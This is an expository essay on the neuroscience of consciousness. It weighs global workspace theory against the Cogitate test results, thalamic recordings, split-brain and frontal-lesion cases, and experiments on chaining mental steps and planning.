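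The first workspace prediction was that the prefrontal cortex would carry the content of what people saw, whether or not it was relevant to their task. It did carry information about the kind of picture. Classifiers trained on prefrontal recordings of irrelevant pictures, made with electrodes inside the skull, could tell faces from objects in about 70 per cent of relevant trials, against 50 per cent by chance. The information lasted only briefly, however long the picture stayed in view. In the visual areas at the back of the brain, accuracy exceeded 95 per cent.

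The prefrontal electrodes gave no usable information about which way a face was turned, though electrodes further back gave a great deal. Magnetic recordings from frontal areas identified the direction 35 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing, and even this may have been signal from further back. The electrodes also could not show which particular face or object a person was looking at. The test required information about both the kind of picture and its direction, so workspace theory passed at most half of it. Ferrante and colleagues also accept that people may still have paid some attention to the kind of picture in the "irrelevant" trials. The frontal cortex clearly carried information about the kind of picture, but this was the one feature that the task could have made important.

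Dehaene answers that the recordings were too coarse. He thinks neurons for different details are mixed together in the prefrontal cortex, and points to the finer recordings in monkeys. This is plausible, but it means the human frontal cortex's role in broadcasting details to other areas is still inferred from animals.

The second prediction was that the prefrontal cortex would ignite briefly when a picture appeared and again when it vanished. Between the two, neurons would store the picture without staying active. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when pictures appeared. In the planned analysis, none showed the predicted pair of responses. A later, less restricted analysis found one electrode that did, but its responses came earlier than the theory had predicted.

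The third prediction concerned communication between distant brain areas. Areas that specialise in faces or objects should synchronise with the prefrontal cortex between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after a picture appears. The planned measure of this was whether the rhythms in two areas stayed in step. Recordings from electrodes inside the skull showed no such link in the predicted period. Magnetic recordings showed an early link at slow rhythms, but the two areas' separate responses to the picture mostly explained it.

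The researchers then tried a measure of whether the rhythms grew stronger and weaker together, even if they were out of step. This time the electrodes showed links between the prefrontal cortex and both the face and the object areas in the predicted period. The scanner showed a link for faces but not for objects. The second measure is less sensitive to noise, so the result is encouraging for workspace theorists. But the researchers chose this measure after the first had failed, so the result justifies another planned test but doesn't count as a success in this one.

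Integrated information theory had trouble too, because the lasting synchrony that it predicted at the back of the cortex did not appear.

### The argument over the second ignition

Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing second response the most serious result for workspace theory. They argue that insensitive equipment cannot explain it, because the same frontal areas responded strongly when pictures appeared, and electrodes in visual areas detected responses when the pictures vanished. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper on how researchers test theories of consciousness, makes the same argument.

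Dehaene says that the second ignition was never a core prediction, and he does not attribute its absence to the equipment. He quotes the 2023 plan, under which it would occur "if this offset is consciously detected". He argues that a picture's disappearance told participants nothing useful, so they may have noticed the picture, turned to other thoughts and missed its end. Ferrante and colleagues find this hard to accept, because a change from a picture to a blank screen is a clear change in what people experience. They also state the agreed criterion for failure without the condition Dehaene quotes.

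A follow-up gives his explanation some independent support. Alex Lepauvre, Dehaene and others added a sound that people had to judge while the pictures came and went. According to Dehaene's lecture, the appearance of a picture delayed the response to the sound, even when the picture needed no response. Its disappearance had only a very small effect, which he thinks may reflect expectation. If the delay measures how long something occupies the workspace, the picture's disappearance hardly entered it. But someone who thinks that people keep seeing a picture after their attention moves elsewhere would predict the same delays. The disagreement is again over Block's question of whether experience exceeds access.

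Dehaene's defence also creates a problem. Under the 2023 plan, the workspace need not stay active throughout a lasting conscious experience, only when something updates it. Suppose a person sees a picture for 1.5 seconds while her workspace is active for 0.2 seconds. For most of that time, her seeing the picture does not consist in any active broadcast. If Dehaene is right that she had already stopped experiencing it, then broadcast and experience match, but people are often wrong about what they are still seeing. If she kept experiencing it, then a content can be conscious while the workspace carries something else, and the things she experiences together at that moment were not together in the workspace.

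*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* also defends the theory by pointing out that all the pictures were clearly visible, so the experiment could not test the theory's central claim about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. That is correct, but it also weakens the results that workspace theorists welcome, because without pictures that people failed to see, nobody can tell whether the brief frontal response occurs only when people consciously see a picture. A second Cogitate experiment compares seen with unseen pictures, but Dehaene noted in February 2026 that the consortium had not yet published it.

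Recordings from single neurons could settle some of the dispute about detail. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

### The thalamus

The Cogitate test compared the front of the cortex with the back. Other recordings suggest that part of the mechanism lies in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes sensory signals to the cortex and links cortical areas with one another.

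*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human brain, describes a study that recorded from the thalamus while people looked at faint faces. The thalamus responded differently to faces people saw and faces they missed. This difference arose after the first sign of awareness in the scalp recordings but before a form of the P300. In a second study, people looked at faint gratings and could not prepare their answer until after a delay. Voltages still differed between seen and unseen gratings, so preparing a particular response cannot explain the difference.

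*Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* reports a similar result in patients who were awake during brain surgery. When they felt a faint touch on the palm, they reported it aloud after a pause. Single neurons below the cortex, including some in the thalamus, responded differently to touches the patients detected than to touches they missed.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications*, discuss a study in Science and go further, calling two groups of thalamic nuclei the "gatekeepers" of conscious perception. The word suggests that the thalamus controls what enters consciousness, but most of these findings show only that its activity correlates with what people report. The thalamus could take part in ignition without controlling it. *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* proposes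 that strong connections from one cortical area to another through the thalamus may help trigger ignition.

This is consistent with the workspace theory, since Dehaene describes conscious access as a state of the thalamus and cortex together. But it suggests that the long cortical connections in the 1998 model do not fully explain how a content enters the workspace. If the thalamus acts as a gate, its cells could help admit a face to the workspace without carrying any information about which face it was.

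### From one stimulus to two

Access unity requires two contents to be available together, but in almost all these experiments people had only one stimulus to notice. A vowel can trigger ignition that reaches the frontal lobes and guides a report without the vowel being joined to anything else the person is conscious of.

The Cogitate pictures give some information about the features of a single object. A person who sees a face turned to the left experiences one thing, yet researchers could tell from the frontal recordings that it was a face, but not reliably which way it was turned. The workspace also extends beyond the frontal cortex, so areas further back may have held the direction. But several areas can form a single workspace only if they share the same content, and in that case the front and back would share the face but not its direction. Finer recordings may still find the direction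 in both.

Dehaene's lecture includes a monkey study that comes closer to showing a combination. The monkeys saw short sequences in which the same picture appeared three times and a different one followed. A grid of electrodes covering four by four millimetres of prefrontal cortex recorded signals for the picture's identity, its place in the sequence and whether the pattern had changed unexpectedly. These kinds of information were at least in the same place, but the recordings do not show that the monkeys could use them jointly, for example by choosing a particular picture only when it came third.

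Human brain recordings by Marti and colleagues are evidence that, when there are two separate stimuli, their contents become available one at a time. This leaves open how two contents could ever be available at once.

A more direct experiment would present a faint vowel and a faint picture together, each strong enough for people to notice it half the time. If the two ignited independently, both would ignite in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of trials. The figure would be lower if the workspace could hold only one at a time, and higher if it combined them into a single content. People would also have to report which vowel came with which picture, because two ignitions in one brain need not produce a usable combination. Moment-to-moment changes in alertness would also raise the figure, so researchers would need to measure alertness separately before concluding that the workspace had combined the two.

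## Patients with divided hemispheres or frontal damage

In a callosotomy, a surgeon cuts the roughly 200 million fibres of the corpus callosum, the main connection that lets one half of the brain use what the other half perceives, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Surgeons performed most of these operations in the 1960s and still use them as a last resort. In some patients they also cut smaller connections between the hemispheres, but the thalamus and other structures below the cortex stay intact.

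### One workspace or two

In the neural version of the theory, an active pattern suppresses its rivals through long connections across the cortex, which keeps the workspace single. After a callosotomy, activity in the left hemisphere can no longer suppress activity in the right by the usual route. Each hemisphere keeps its own sensory areas and prefrontal cortex, so each should still be able to ignite and broadcast.

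According to De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, global workspace theory seems to imply that split-brain patients have two consciousnesses, although workspace theorists have not been very explicit about these patients. *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017) attributes the same prediction to the theory.

If dividing a patient's hemispheres creates two workspaces, a word that reaches one hemisphere should guide only the responses that hemisphere controls. The patient should also keep more in mind than other people, because each workspace would have its own capacity. And two tasks should stop delaying each other if each hemisphere handles one of them.

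The theory could also allow a single workspace, sustained by the remaining connections. Ignition amplifies weak signals, so a thin connection might be enough. Suppose the right hemisphere needs 5 units of input from the left to ignite, and an intact corpus callosum supplies 100. A tenth of the fibres would supply 10, and the content would still reach full strength on the other side. With these made-up numbers, sharing would survive most of the cut and then fail abruptly. But the remaining fibres would also have to carry the content itself. A signal that something had appeared on the left could alert the right hemisphere without identifying it.

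### What patients can combine

The classic experiments use the fact that each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient shown the word "TAXABLE" with "TAX" to the left of centre and "ABLE" to the right. The patient says "ABLE" when asked to say the word, but typically writes "TAX" when asked to write it with the left hand.

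This is a failure of access unity, because each half of the word is available for some response but no response can draw on both. Yet patients say they feel unchanged by the operation.

Some information also crosses between the hemispheres. According to de Haan and colleagues, patients can tell whether two sloping lines, one in each half of the visual field, would meet if extended, and they can see movement between a dot on the left and a dot on the right. They can also report that something appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field. Patients in the early studies who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify what was there.

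In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto, Neville and colleagues argued that split-brain surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. The patients could not compare pictures across the two halves of the visual field. But in many other tasks they recognised the location, orientation and identity of things on either side well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. This was also true on trials where they were confident of their answers, and the researchers took that confidence as a sign of conscious perception.

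De Haan and colleagues report a finding that is hard to explain if the two hemispheres are fully separate. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left, and matched pictures to words far better when they appeared on the right. How well he did depended on which hemisphere saw the picture, but not on which hand he used or whether he answered by speaking.

### Cues between the hemispheres

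Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that two conscious systems could produce the same results by cueing each other. One hemisphere can start a tiny movement of the eyes or face that shows the other where something appeared. These patients had surgery years before the tests, so they had plenty of time to learn such signals.

An older experiment shows how much information can cross in this way. Researchers flashed a number from 2 to 9 on the left, and a patient known as LB named it correctly, but took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one "stood out". His speaking hemisphere obtained the answer slowly, from a short list. Choosing among eight equally likely numbers takes only three bits of information, so this method could not convey an unfamiliar scene.

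Either hemisphere may also be able to direct either hand in simple pointing tasks, which can look like shared understanding. When patient JW saw the word "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. With "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. He never drew the food, so Volz and colleagues conclude that each hemisphere had directed the same hand in turn.

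Control of the hand cannot explain correct spoken answers about things on the left. Volz and colleagues suggest that these answers come from cueing or from transfer through structures below the cortex. Response times might have revealed slow cueing, but Pinto and colleagues did not report them for the spoken tasks. They did find similar response times for pointing with either hand, which counts against slow cueing in that task. Volz and colleagues reply that years of practice could make cueing fast.

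The two sides of this debate partly disagree about what unity is. De Haan and colleagues ask whether there is one subject or two, but even one subject could have experiences that do not combine. *Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (2021) separates unity of agency from unity of experience and finds it uncertain whether Pinto's well-studied patient DDC has either. Behaviour that looks unified could come from two systems that cooperate well.

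For workspace theory, what the route between the hemispheres makes possible matters more than the route itself. *Visual integration across fixation* describes two experiments with DDC. He was very poor at matching two things on opposite sides of the point he was looking at, yet felt very confident about his answers. When the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time, he could combine the two sides. He therefore had some access unity after a delay, but his confidence did not reliably indicate when he had it.

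DDC's confidence suggests how felt unity could survive a divided workspace. The hemisphere that judges whether a match was easy can use only the contents that reach it, and a missing content may go unnoticed. Each workspace might then support its own impression of unity. De Haan and colleagues derive an alternative from recurrent processing theory, in which the patient still has one mind and the operation has only made its contents harder to report together. Almost all reports of feeling unchanged come from the hemisphere that speaks, so they do not settle which account is right.

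### Signs of doubled capacity

A better test of the number of workspaces is whether patients can do more at once than people with an intact corpus callosum. Volz and colleagues describe an experiment by Holtzman and Gazzaniga in which patients saw two sequences of patterns, one on each side, and could remember both well enough to match either with a later sequence. The control group could not. In another experiment, by Luck and colleagues, patients found a target among other items about twice as fast when the items were spread over both sides than when they were all on one. The control group was no faster when the items were spread out.

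These advantages are hard to explain if everything had to pass through the same small workspace, but looking for a shape on two sides at once need not involve conscious access on both. Other capacities seem to stay shared between the hemispheres. In Holtzman and colleagues' 1981 experiments, patients could use locations on either side to direct attention, even though they could not explicitly compare those locations. De Haan and colleagues mention a study in which the P300, a late brain wave once proposed as a signature of conscious access, was smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once. If each hemisphere had an independent workspace, a target on one side should not have reduced the response to the other.

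De Haan and colleagues, who include supporters of both positions such as Pinto and Volz, agree that the evidence cannot show how many conscious agents there are. They propose asking the patient to choose silently among four options and to indicate the choice by imagining a particular activity. A brain scan might then reveal what each hemisphere chose. Unrelated choices would be evidence for two decision-makers.

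Agreement would be harder to interpret. Two independent choosers with no preferences would agree on 25 per cent of trials. But the hemispheres have spent a lifetime in one person and may share habits. If each favoured the same option 70 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly, they would agree on

0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52,

or 52 per cent of trials, without exchanging anything. Researchers would first have to measure each hemisphere's preferences.

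### One centimetre of fibres

Newer cases show more clearly how much connection between the hemispheres is enough. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, known as BT, who still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back (*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, 2025). According to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), BT's surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because a blood vessel was becoming congested.

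BT's remaining fibres normally connect visual areas, so the researchers expected him to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands. He could do both. The scores below are correct answers out of total attempts.

| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | Not tested |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | Not tested |
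| Show where a finger was touched, using the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Show the matching place on the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object held in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

The contrast is strong for TJ's sense of touch. She located every touch with the hand that was touched but hardly any with the other hand, and she said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand. Some other scores are weak evidence by themselves. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, and Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because it was not reliably better than guessing. Five attempts are too few to show that he lacked the ability.

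TJ also could not arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and said that something was wrong with her vision. She then quickly made most of the patterns with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that her left hemisphere had invented a reason for a problem it did not understand. This was a single observation, but it bears on felt unity because it fits a system that keeps producing one coherent account even when it lacks the relevant information.

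Brain scans supported the same conclusion. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, studied resting brain activity in patients from this group. They compared four people with complete cuts and two with partial cuts to 100 healthy adults, according to Petrova (2025) in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. After a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was much less synchronised. In both patients with partial cuts, including BT, it looked almost normal.

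Synchrony alone does not show that the hemispheres share contents. According to a later conference abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, some networks for sensation and movement still appeared connected after a complete cut, although the patients' behaviour showed that information was not crossing. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* suggests that routes through the cerebellum could maintain some of this synchrony. BT's case is more convincing because his behaviour and his scans agree.

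His case fits the idea that a workspace could stay whole until very little connection is left. It also shows that access unity doesn't require a direct connection between the prefrontal areas of the two hemispheres if a longer route can link them. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that they saw signs of unusual routes from the front of the brain to the back. But BT had six years to adapt, while the other three were between six months and almost three years past surgery. Earlier patients who kept a similar remnant sometimes lost the ability to combine particular kinds of information, especially when tested soon after surgery. The remnant may therefore let the brain restore unity over time rather than preserve it from the first day.

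BT's case does not favour workspace theory over its main rival, integrated information theory. In *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a symposium of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Christof Koch argues that integrated information theory predicts a sudden division of the mind when the last important fibres are lost. He also counts BT's surviving posterior fibres as support for placing consciousness at the back of the cortex. Without a patient who kept only fibres at the front, nobody can tell whether the position of the remnant matters or only its size.

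Results from the new group also weaken the case for undivided control. At the same symposium, Miller reported that some of the patients with complete cuts showed no sign of a unified control system when they did a computerised version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes. This finding has so far appeared only in a conference abstract. Miller's and Pinto's results could both be correct if Pinto's patients had learned, over a longer time, to use cues or surviving connections that the newer patients had not yet mastered.

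### The delay that survives the cut

If a complete cut between the hemispheres leaves two workspaces, a quick task in one hemisphere should no longer delay a quick task in the other. Harold Pashler and colleagues tested this in 1994 by giving split-brain patients a separate task for each hemisphere. Each hemisphere saw its own stimulus and responded with the hand it controlled. When the second stimulus followed soon after the first, the second response was still delayed, much as it is in other people.

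The simplest conclusion is that the central bottleneck lies below the cortex or depends on connections there. This would count against a theory that attributes the bottleneck to a workspace in long cortical connections, because the workspace could divide while the bottleneck stayed whole.

Richard Ivry and colleagues gave a different explanation in 1998. They also found the delay in a split-brain patient, but asked which stage of processing had to wait. In some blocks, the two tasks used conflicting rules for matching stimuli to responses, which made the decisions harder. This slowed the control group, and the extra time did not shrink when the gap between tasks was short, which is the usual result if the second decision has to wait for the first. The conflict hardly slowed the patient, and the little extra time it added shrank at short gaps, as if the harder decision took place during the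 wait.

This pattern suggests that the patient's hemispheres chose their responses in parallel but had to take turns starting the movements. He might also have held back the second response because he thought the task required it. A later study by Hazeltine, Weinstein and Ivry, *Parallel response selection after callosotomy*, also supports parallel selection, and de Haan and colleagues list it among the signs of independent processing.

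The same delay may therefore have different causes before and after surgery. In people with an intact brain, a cortical workspace could still be what makes decisions wait their turn. After a complete cut, there could be two such workspaces, with the delay coming from a shared limit on starting movements. Ivry's result rests on very few people, but it means we can't infer from the delay alone that a single workspace survives. Recordings like those of Marti and colleagues would help test this. If the decision no longer has to wait after surgery, the late brain waves for the second stimulus should come on time while the key press still comes late.

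Musslick and Cohen propose that people do tasks one at a time because the tasks share representations. As this would predict, separating the hemispheres seems to have removed the interference between the two rules, since performance was no worse when the rules conflicted. But a delay remained, so shared representations cannot be the only reason people do tasks one at a time.

On either explanation, these patients are an actual case of a queue without access unity. They can respond to two stimuli one after the other yet be unable to say whether the two were the same.

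### Planning when the goal is in view

Frontal damage raises the separate question of whether a goal in the workspace is enough to direct a search. In 1982, Tim Shallice published a planning test called the Tower of London. It has three coloured beads and three pegs, which can hold one, two and three beads respectively. The person must turn one arrangement into another in as few moves as possible, moving one bead at a time.

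Suppose a blue bead lies on top of a red one on the tallest peg, and a green bead is on the shortest. In the target, green is at the bottom of the middle peg with blue on top of it. Moving blue first puts it on the correct peg but in the wrong position, so the person has to see in advance that green must go first. There are only 36 possible arrangements, but the task is difficult because a move that looks like progress can block the next one.

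Shallice found that patients with damage to the front of the left hemisphere did worse on the test than patients with damage elsewhere. The target arrangement was in front of them throughout, so their failures did not come from losing access to the goal. They may instead have had trouble producing possible moves, keeping an imagined arrangement in mind while judging it, or resisting the first attractive move. The test cannot easily separate these difficulties, since a person who acts too soon and a person who cannot imagine the result may make the same mistake.

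In 1991, Shallice and Paul Burgess studied a different kind of failure in three patients with head injuries involving the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of standard tests of frontal function. But all three had severe difficulty dividing their time among several simple tasks without cues for when to switch. In one test they had about 15 minutes to do some of each of six tasks, and they tended to spend too long on one. In another, they had to run errands in a shopping street while following a few rules.

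The researchers ruled out poor memory for the instructions and lack of motivation. They proposed that the patients could form an intention but not reactivate it later unless something in front of them prompted them. Someone halfway through a page of sums sees the next sum, but nothing on the page shows that it is time to stop. The patients could solve problems within a task, so at least part of their ability to search for solutions was working, but they had trouble switching goals at the right time.

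### Goals that people state and do not follow

John Duncan and colleagues described the gap between knowing and doing most directly in 1996, calling it goal neglect. In their task, pairs of letters and digits appear quickly side by side, and the person reads aloud the letters on one side. Near the end of each series, a plus sign means to read from the right, and a minus sign means to read from the left. Some people with frontal damage ignored the sign altogether, though they had understood the rule and could state it. Some people without brain damage did the same, mostly those with low scores on tests of general reasoning.

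A person who can report the rule but does not follow it may have only letters in the workspace when the sign appears. She states the rule before or after the series, while the neglect happens in the middle of it. She may have the rule in memory and bring it into the workspace when someone asks. Baars's driver who forgot the grocery store could also have said where he had meant to stop. Her report therefore does not show that a goal can be in the workspace without directing anything.

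Another explanation is that the goal is active but too weak to prevail over competing goals. Duncan and colleagues found that neglect was common when a task was new, had several requirements and gave little feedback about errors. Pointing out the neglected rule usually helped. They later found that longer instructions caused more neglect, even when some of the rules did not apply to the current trials. If the rule could not reach the processes that control reading, a reminder should make little difference. Competition among weak goals explains the pattern better, and workspace theory already includes such competition.

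Brenda Milner's observations of patients with frontal damage are stronger evidence for a real separation. In her test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the correct rule changes without warning. Some patients could say what the test required, or that a choice was wrong, yet kept sorting by the old rule. They spoke and acted close together in time, so the knowledge is less likely to have been merely in storage. Even so, their grasp of the rule could have been strong enough for them to state it but too weak to override the habit of sorting the old way.

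It is also unclear what counts as being in the workspace. If a patient can state a sorting rule but cannot follow it, workspace theorists could say that the rule never fully entered the workspace, since conscious access includes flexible control. That would protect the theory from these cases, but a spoken report would then no longer be enough to show that a content had entered. If they keep report as the test, broadcasting a goal does not guarantee that the processes for choosing actions will use it. Something in the brain has to give a stated goal control over action, and the frontal patients suggest that this can fail even when they can easily state the goal.

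## Experiments on chained mental steps and planning

Following a goal usually takes chaining, the psychologists' term for a series of mental steps, each using the result of the one before. The woman planning dinner may add the lasagne's cooking time to the current time, then compare the result with the time her guests arrive. A general search needs a lot of chaining, because judging an option requires first working out where it leads. If chaining requires conscious access, the workspace contributes something to planning that specialist processes cannot provide alone.

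### Add two, then compare with five

Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene studied a two-step chain in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009). People saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and judged whether the result was larger or smaller than five.

In one part of the study, the researchers masked the digit by flashing it very briefly next to other shapes so that participants did not notice it, then had them guess. *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales* (Dehaene, 2009), a set of lecture slides, shows four tasks with the digits 2, 4, 6 and 8. Participants named the digit, did the arithmetic alone, compared the digit with five, or did the arithmetic and then the comparison. They beat chance on each of the first three tasks but performed at chance on the fourth.

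The writer Kaj Sotala reports in his *Book Summary* of Dehaene's *Consciousness and the Brain* that people forced to guess typically got a single operation right about half of the time. That is well above the 25 per cent expected from chance when naming one of four digits. It can't be the right figure for the comparison, which has only two possible answers, so chance alone would give 50 per cent.

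Most digits are a poor test of chaining. With 2, 6 or 8, someone who forgot to add two and just compared the digit with five would still answer correctly. Only 4 gives different answers under the two procedures, because 4 is smaller than five and 4 + 2 is larger. For subtraction, only 6 does. Dehaene's slides therefore plot performance on these incongruent trials.

The two-step task can also be solved in one step, because adding two and comparing the result with five always gives the same answer as comparing the original digit with three. People can compare an unseen digit with a fixed number, so an unconscious process could in principle have produced the right answers. The failure seems to have been in passing the result of the addition to the comparison.

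The unseen digits may simply have been too weak, however. Suppose the unconscious addition really works on a third of trials and people guess on the rest. They would then be right on 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 50 per cent of trials, which matches Sotala's figure. If the comparison also works on a third of trials, independently of the addition, both work on only a ninth. People would then get

1/9 + (8/9 × 1/2) = 0.56,

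or 56 per cent of the two-step answers right, even if nothing prevented chaining. A small experiment could easily miss the difference between 56 and 50 per cent. But if both steps tend to work on the same trials, because some flashes happen to be stronger than others, the figure could be as high as 67 per cent, which would be much easier to detect. Performance at chance is therefore reasonable evidence that chaining needs awareness, but not conclusive evidence.

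It is also unclear what counts as one step. To compare an unseen digit with five and press a key, the brain has to identify the digit, represent its size, categorize it and select a finger. According to *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*, Dehaene and his colleagues think that people consciously prepare a "chain of processes" from the instructions, which then runs on unseen digits. So several stages can follow one another without awareness if the connections between them are ready. Sackur and Dehaene's participants also knew their instructions in advance, but perhaps they had no ready connection between adding and comparing. Long practice might create one, and people would then be able to do the two-step task on unseen digits.

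### Even visible digits do not produce a neat sequence

When people could see the digit, they could do both steps, but the steps overlapped. Sackur and Dehaene examined response times, and in some trials used a cue to control when people answered, which can show how far the calculation has got by then. They found that the comparison began before the addition had finished, and at first used the digit on the screen instead of the sum. Someone who saw a 4 would begin to favour "smaller", and would have to overcome this tendency once they had the sum, 6.

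This result is surprising if conscious thought is a strict sequence in which each elementary operation passes its result to the next, a scheme that Sackur and Dehaene trace back to the mathematician Alan Turing. The person may feel that she added first and compared second, but her brain did part of the work in parallel.

Broadcasting could explain the overlap. If the workspace sends the 4 to every specialist process, the comparison process receives it at the same time as the addition process and can start before the addition is finished, unless something prevents it. Broadcasting makes chaining possible because any specialist can receive the result of any other, but it also delivers contents to specialists before they should use them. Running the steps in order therefore requires control over which process acts on a content and when. Sackur and Dehaene describe chaining as slow, effortful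 and dependent on conscious control.

Passing the result of one mental step to the next also seems to take time. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) had people do two quick tasks in sequence, with the tasks either independent or chained. Chaining made responses slower and more variable, beyond the ordinary dual-task delay. Researchers have since tried to reproduce such chains in computer models. For example, *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) uses a network of simulated neurons, and *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) uses a network that learns to add by repeated counting.

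### Adding up arrows

People can combine several barely visible stimuli, which at first seems to conflict with the result for digits. In *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* (de Lange, van Gaal and colleagues, 2011), 16 people saw a series of five arrows and judged whether more pointed left or right. The arrows were easy or hard to see depending on the type of mask, but they lasted equally long in both conditions.

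People chose correctly on 81 per cent of trials with clear arrows and 60 per cent with unclear ones. Even with unclear arrows, they did better when more of the arrows agreed, reaching 73 per cent when all five pointed the same way, so their brains must have been adding up the evidence. According to Sotala's *Book Summary*, Dehaene explains this by treating the adding-up as a single operation. A circuit can keep a running total without awareness, but no other process can use that total in a further calculation.

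One finding supports this explanation. When the arrows were clear, people gave the last arrow less weight if the earlier ones had strongly favoured one side. When the arrows were unclear, the total had no reliable effect on the weight of the next arrow. But even after four clear arrows in the same direction, the fifth still had a sizeable influence on people's choices. The experiment therefore does not quite support the further claim in Dehaene's account, as Sotala reports it, that people who see the arrows can stop after three that agree because the remaining two cannot change the majority.

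The experiment also helps answer the objection that unseen stimuli are just weaker. De Lange and colleagues found that a single unclear arrow sped up the response to a second arrow pointing the same way by 55 milliseconds, and a clear one by 50, which suggests that both made a similar initial impression on the brain. A weak initial signal therefore does not explain why people used the total only when they saw the arrows well. But the unclear arrows were not completely invisible. In a separate test with six options, people identified 31 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The experiment therefore compared good and poor visibility, not strictly conscious and unconscious perception.

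Dehaene (2009), in *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes*, suggests two reasons why a chain of mental steps might need conscious access. First, an unseen stimulus usually stops affecting responses after about half a second, so an unconscious result may be gone before the next step can use it. Second, conscious access may allow more flexible responses. Philip Merikle and colleagues had people name a colour that appeared after a colour word, and the word named a different colour on 75 per cent of trials. People who could see the word learned to expect the other colour, and became faster when word and colour disagreed. When a mask hid the word, people were faster when the two agreed, as usual.

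The evidence about flexibility is mixed. Dehaene warns in his lecture slides from the same year that researchers no longer consider an earlier experiment of this kind conclusive. Unseen cues can also influence which of two tasks people carry out, but only after they have practised hundreds of times with visible cues. This fits Baars's view that practised tasks stop needing the workspace.

### The claim that people solve unseen sums

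In 2012, Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues reported that people could unconsciously do arithmetic with several steps. They showed a problem such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye and rapidly changing coloured patterns to the other. The patterns can keep a picture out of awareness for a second or more, much longer than an ordinary mask can. People then read aloud a visible number, and they were slightly faster when it was the answer to the hidden problem, in this case 2. The researchers found this effect for subtraction but not for addition.

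To reach 2, the brain would have to chain two steps, subtracting 3 from 9 and then 4 from the result. If the effect is real, chaining does not require conscious access, although it might still do so when the combinations are unfamiliar or the numbers disappear quickly.

Sklar and colleagues had excluded people whose scores on an awareness test suggested they had noticed the hidden problems. In 2017 David Shanks raised a statistical objection to this kind of selection. Awareness tests are imprecise. Someone who can detect the hidden material 60 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50, will score 50 per cent or less on about one in ten 50-trial tests, and would then count as unaware. Selecting people by their low scores therefore brings in some who had bad luck on the test and saw more than their scores suggest. A few such people could produce a small effect on reading speed.

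Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the original data in 2018. When they accounted for variation among the numbers read aloud as well as among the people, the evidence for an effect was generally weak. A direct test did not support the difference between subtraction and addition. In other experiments with hidden numbers, a hidden 4 helps people respond to a visible 5 more than to a visible 9. If people had calculated an answer, it should also have helped them somewhat in reading numbers close to it, but Moors and Hesselmann found no such pattern.

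Andrew Karpinski and colleagues repeated the experiment but did not reproduce the original pattern of results. The claim about unseen sums is therefore too uncertain to refute Sackur and Dehaene. But the failed replication does not show that unconscious chaining is impossible.

Other research suggests that people may combine two numbers they are not aware of seeing. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* cites several claims that people can integrate information unconsciously, which it defines as producing a new representation from two or more unconscious ones. Unconsciously adding 3 and 4 to get 7 would qualify, but it would be chaining only if a second operation then used the 7. Evidence for integration therefore does not settle whether chaining needs the workspace.

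### Stopping at a large loss

In 2012, Quentin Huys and colleagues studied how people choose what to work out next, a choice that sums with a fixed procedure do not involve. People in the study moved between six boxes. Each box allowed two moves, and each move led to a known box and a known gain or loss of money. After learning the moves, people had to plan a sequence of a given length that earned as much as possible.

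With two options at each step, there are 2³ = 8 sequences of three moves and 2⁸ = 256 sequences of eight, which is more than anyone can comfortably imagine in a few seconds. Huys and colleagues inferred which sequences people had considered by fitting models of planning to their choices. People tended to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss, which researchers call pruning.

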